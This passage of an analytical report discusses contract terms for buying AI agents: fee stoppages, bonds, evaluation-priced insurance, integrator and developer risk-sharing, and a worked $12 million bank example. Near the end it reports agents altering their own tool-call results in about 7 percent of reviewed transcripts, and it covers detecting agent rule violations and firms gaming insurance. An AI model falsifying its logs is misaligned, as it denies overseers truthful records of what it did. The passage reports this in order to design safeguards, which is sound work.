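| Stopped fee | A false alarm costs days of fees, not the whole price | Little effect unless many buyers stop paying together | Covers every change the buyer tests |
| Gate for each major version | The same test errors can recur with every version | The developer can keep a separate version for this buyer | Covers major changes, but the parties may disagree about what is major |
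| Repayment | No test needed, but rare incidents reveal little about care | Little effect if limited to one buyer's fees | Covers any change that causes a listed incident |
| Bond | Depends on who checks the claim | A shared bond may run out if many customers claim | Works for as long as the deposit remains |
| Warranty | No test needed, but the customer must prove the fault | Claims add up across customers | Covers updates if the wording includes them |
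| Insurance priced on test results | Bad scores produce wrong premiums | The insurer can combine many customers' losses | The insurer has to test again and adjust the premium |

Stopping the fee deals best with updates, while a warranty or insurance deals best with the developer's other customers, so a sensible contract would combine several terms.

### Bonds that pay automatically

Hua and colleagues built a bond system for AI agents. An agent's provider deposits money and makes promises that software can check, such as that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The system records each action the agent takes through outside software and sends the user a signed code that would reveal any later change to the record. A user who suspects a breach posts a small deposit and files a claim. The provider then has three days to give the records to an independent verifier. If the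 records prove the breach, the user receives a fixed sum. The user also wins if the records are missing or altered.

On three sets of test tasks, the system detected 63.6 percent of the runs in which an agent broke a rule, and 79.8 percent when the researchers made agents keep clearer records, for example of what the user had authorised. These averages depend heavily on a set of deliberate attacks, for which a rule could name the exact phishing link that the agent must not send. The system did much worse on simulated customer service for airlines and shops, which is closest to the bank's assistant. There it detected 49 of the 274 runs with violations (18 percent) using the original records, and 164 (60 percent) using the clearer ones.

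It also raised false alarms in 6.7 percent of the runs without a violation, so a buyer who checked every conversation could get far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 100,000 conversations. At the average rates, the system would detect about 64 of these but raise nearly 6,700 false alarms. Requiring users to file claims avoids some of these false alarms, but a person should still review each claim before any payment.

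The system assumes that the provider installs the recording software properly and that the agent can't tamper with it. It covers only rules that software can check, so it can't cover a promise not to give bad financial advice. A dishonest provider could also cause breaches in its own accounts and drain the deposit before its customers file claims.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a bond that covers only the loss left after a repair. If an agent deletes too many database records, for example, the system restores what it can from a backup, then pays a capped sum for the rest. In a simulation, this cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and backups alone.

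An ordinary escrow account run by a trusted platform did exactly as well as the researchers' blockchain system, so a buyer that trusts the account holder doesn't need the blockchain. A deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. The bond also excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers, so it would leave out much of what the bank fears most.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an escrow that pays without the buyer's approval. In one example, a travel agency's AI agent collects its fee by supplying a computer-checked proof that it has booked a family's trip and obtained the visa. If the authorities refuse the visa or the deadline passes, the family gets its money back. A buyer therefore can't avoid paying by withholding approval, but few safety requirements are precise enough for such a proof.

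Other proposals are less developed. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent should forfeit its fee and pay a penalty if it violates its limits, but leaves the detailed design to later work. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, combine a bond with regular renewal of an agent's permission to operate, but explicitly exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm.

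### Insurance priced on test results

Insurance can cover losses that are too large for a single company's bond. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using evaluation scores to help set premiums, because AI changes too quickly for past claims to predict future losses. Insurers would encourage or require regular retesting. A slightly wrong score would then make the premium slightly wrong, whereas at a payment gate it could cost the seller the whole payment. An insurer also loses money if it relies on a bad test, unlike an assessor who earns a fixed fee. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in this approach.

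Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer and charging riskier customers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that premiums for advanced AI may be too crude to produce the right amount of care. Premiums can still discourage risky activity by making it more expensive, and insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards.

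*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 jobs in which an AI agent handled a customer's money and failed 15 percent of the time on average. An insurer that knew each risk exactly and charged only the expected loss became insolvent. When it doubled its premiums, the share of jobs with insurance fell from 44.6 to 12.6 percent. When it recognised none of the risk, it charged nothing and insured 82 percent of jobs, but lost about 48 times as much money. Strong demand for cheap insurance is therefore not evidence that the test scores used to price it are right.

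In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make decisions for 300 simulated companies. Access to insurance raised the share of companies using AI from 75 to 84 percent and cut the average number of bankruptcies from 4.33 to 1.33. But the simulation held moral hazard constant, so insured companies did not become less careful, and the results can't show how insurance would affect safety.

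An insured company could also manipulate the policy. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a company that reports a reliable model but runs a worse one, or spreads its activity across related firms so that each seems less risky. An unreliable model might also look safe because many of its actions fail. In one trial, about 36 percent of the instructions from the model Kimi-K2.5 were in an invalid format. Chen proposes combining the related firms' risks, penalising false reports about the model, and charging a fee for invalid instructions, but warns that a contract can be impossible to manipulate and still cover an unsafe agent.

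Insurers have to estimate losses before they can set premiums. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate them from an agent's observed behaviour, and notes that other proposals leave the estimate outside the contract. Even a good estimate for one customer would not be enough, because a fault in one provider's model could bring thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of business deployments depend on three model providers, and therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from such faults for now. An integrator's policy could then exclude faults in the provider's model, which the integrator can't control.

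### Should the developer or the integrator bear the condition?

Osmundsen's rule is that an incentive should depend on something the supplier controls. A turnkey contractor directs the drilling and manages the other suppliers. An integrator chooses a model, writes its instructions and decides which tools it can use, but doesn't control how the developer trains the model or when the developer withdraws an old version.

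In a "shared risk" drilling contract, each party accepts the risk it is best qualified to take, and the parties behind the bank's assistant could divide their risk in a similar way. The integrator can block unauthorised transfers with an ordinary software check, whatever the model attempts, so the integrator should lose money if they occur. It can do less about a model that has become too agreeable, so the developer should bear most of that risk. If the bank gives the assistant access to the wrong database, the bank should bear the loss.

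An integrator can pass its duties on to the developer by putting matching terms in their contract. If the model then causes a failure, the integrator would also owe the developer less. At a minimum, the integrator needs notice before the model changes, continued access to the approved version for several months, and records of which version handled each request.

A small integrator may not get any of these. GSA's March draft would have made contractors responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to a federal agency. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every term, even though it bought access through a standard online agreement it couldn't negotiate.

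Such a company could keep a second approved model ready, or charge more for the risk. Or the bank could contract directly with the developer for the model and pay the integrator only for the rest. A bank has more bargaining power than a small integrator, but two contracts make it easier for each supplier to blame the other.

In drilling, an operator that causes a loss pays the contractor a day rate for the repair, and a similar rule could help settle such cases. If the bank insists on a particular model and that model fails, the bank could pay for the integrator's time and extend the deadline. If the integrator chose the model, it would lose its fee while the service was down, but it would owe no further penalty if the developer had changed the model without notice. To find the cause, an assessor could test the old and new versions with the same instructions, tools and questions, if the developer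 still offered the old one.

Suppliers that depend on each other can also share a reward. Brandon, who worked for an oilfield service company, describes a horizontal well in Texas where Baker Hughes put several services under one team. The well took 27 days against a target of 35, and both the team and the drilling contractor earned a bonus. One well isn't enough to show that the bonus sped up the work, but the arrangement gave each company a reason to help the other. An AI buyer could similarly split a bonus between the integrator and the developer.

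### A $12 million contract

Suppose a large bank buys a customer-service assistant from an integrator for one year, for $12 million. The bank will pay $2.4 million when the assistant passes the first evaluation, and $600,000 a month for 12 months. It puts the remaining $2.4 million in escrow as a holdback, due three months after the year ends.

The monthly fee works out to $20,000 a day and stops while the assistant is out of service because of a fault. If the bank chooses to keep using a faulty version while its staff check every answer, it pays half the fee. The integrator must have every major version tested. If it installs a version that then fails two tests in a row, it also loses $200,000 of the holdback. A privacy breach costs the integrator $15,000 per affected customer, paid to those customers from the escrow.

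The assistant passes, and the integrator collects its first $2.4 million. In the fifth month the integrator switches to a newer model, which fails both tests. The integrator takes 10 days to restore the old version, so it loses $200,000 in fees and $200,000 of the holdback. In the ninth month the assistant sends 40 customers' account details to the wrong people. The integrator reports this the same day and repairs the fault in five days. It loses another $100,000 in fees and $600,000 of the holdback.

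| Part of the price | Integrator receives | Integrator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance payment | $2.4 million | Nothing |
| Monthly fees | $6.9 million | $300,000 |
| Holdback | $1.6 million | $800,000 |
| Total | $10.9 million | $1.1 million |

If payment had depended on a single safety evaluation at the start, the integrator would have collected the whole $12 million and lost nothing in the fifth or ninth month.

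The $200,000 charge is needed because stopping the fee mainly rewards quick repairs. Suppose careful checks on the new model would have cost $150,000 and cut its chance of failing from 50 to 10 percent. Without the charge, the checks would save the integrator an average of only $80,000 in fees lost to a 10-day stoppage, so it would skip them. With the charge, they would save it $160,000, enough to make them worthwhile. This is the incentive condition for a payment gate applied to a single update.

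Requiring two failures protects the integrator from bad luck. In the earlier example, an unchanged assistant had about an 18 percent chance of failing one 2,000-conversation test, but only about a 3 percent chance of failing two independent tests. If the second test took three days, a single false alarm would cost the integrator $60,000.

The developer loses much less. If the integrator normally pays it $150,000 a month for tokens, the 15 days without service cost the developer about $75,000, unless the two companies have agreed matching terms.

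The holdback is also too small to cover a major breach. After the failed update, $2.2 million remains, but a leak affecting 1,000 customers would require $15 million. The bank should require insurance for larger losses and check that the policy covers faults in the underlying model.

### Costs, hidden incidents and disputes

A holdback costs a small company more than a large one. The integrator in the example earns its $2.4 million holdback gradually and waits an average of nine months for it. If it borrows at 15 percent a year, the delay costs $270,000, compared with $90,000 for a company that borrows at 5 percent. The bank could release part of the money each quarter, or accept a bond from a financial company instead of holding money back. But the bond issuer may ask a small integrator for collateral, which ties up money again.

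Deductions also give the integrator a reason to hide incidents. The contract can counter this with a much larger deduction for a hidden incident than for a reported one. In the example, the integrator lost $600,000 for the breach it reported. If being caught hiding a breach would cost it the remaining $2.2 million, reporting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is above 27 percent. The bank can raise that chance by keeping its own logs.

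The agent itself may also falsify the logs. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a 2026 hacking incident, which found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. The logs should therefore go straight to storage that neither the agent nor the integrator can edit, and missing logs should count against the integrator.

Testing each major version will delay some improvements. The integrator can keep earning the full fee on the old version in the meantime, so it has no urgent need to install an untested one. If the assessor is late, the bank could pay the integrator for each day of delay. That is safer than the drillers' rule that silence counts as acceptance, because the untested version stays out of use.

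Each added condition gives the parties something else to disagree about. Hydro reported few contract changes and low administrative costs, and Osmundsen writes that such contracts were simple to run because the parties generally kept to the agreed benchmarks. Fixed charges would help an AI buyer in the same way. An expert would only have to decide whether a version had failed or how many customers a breach had affected, without having to put a price on the failure.
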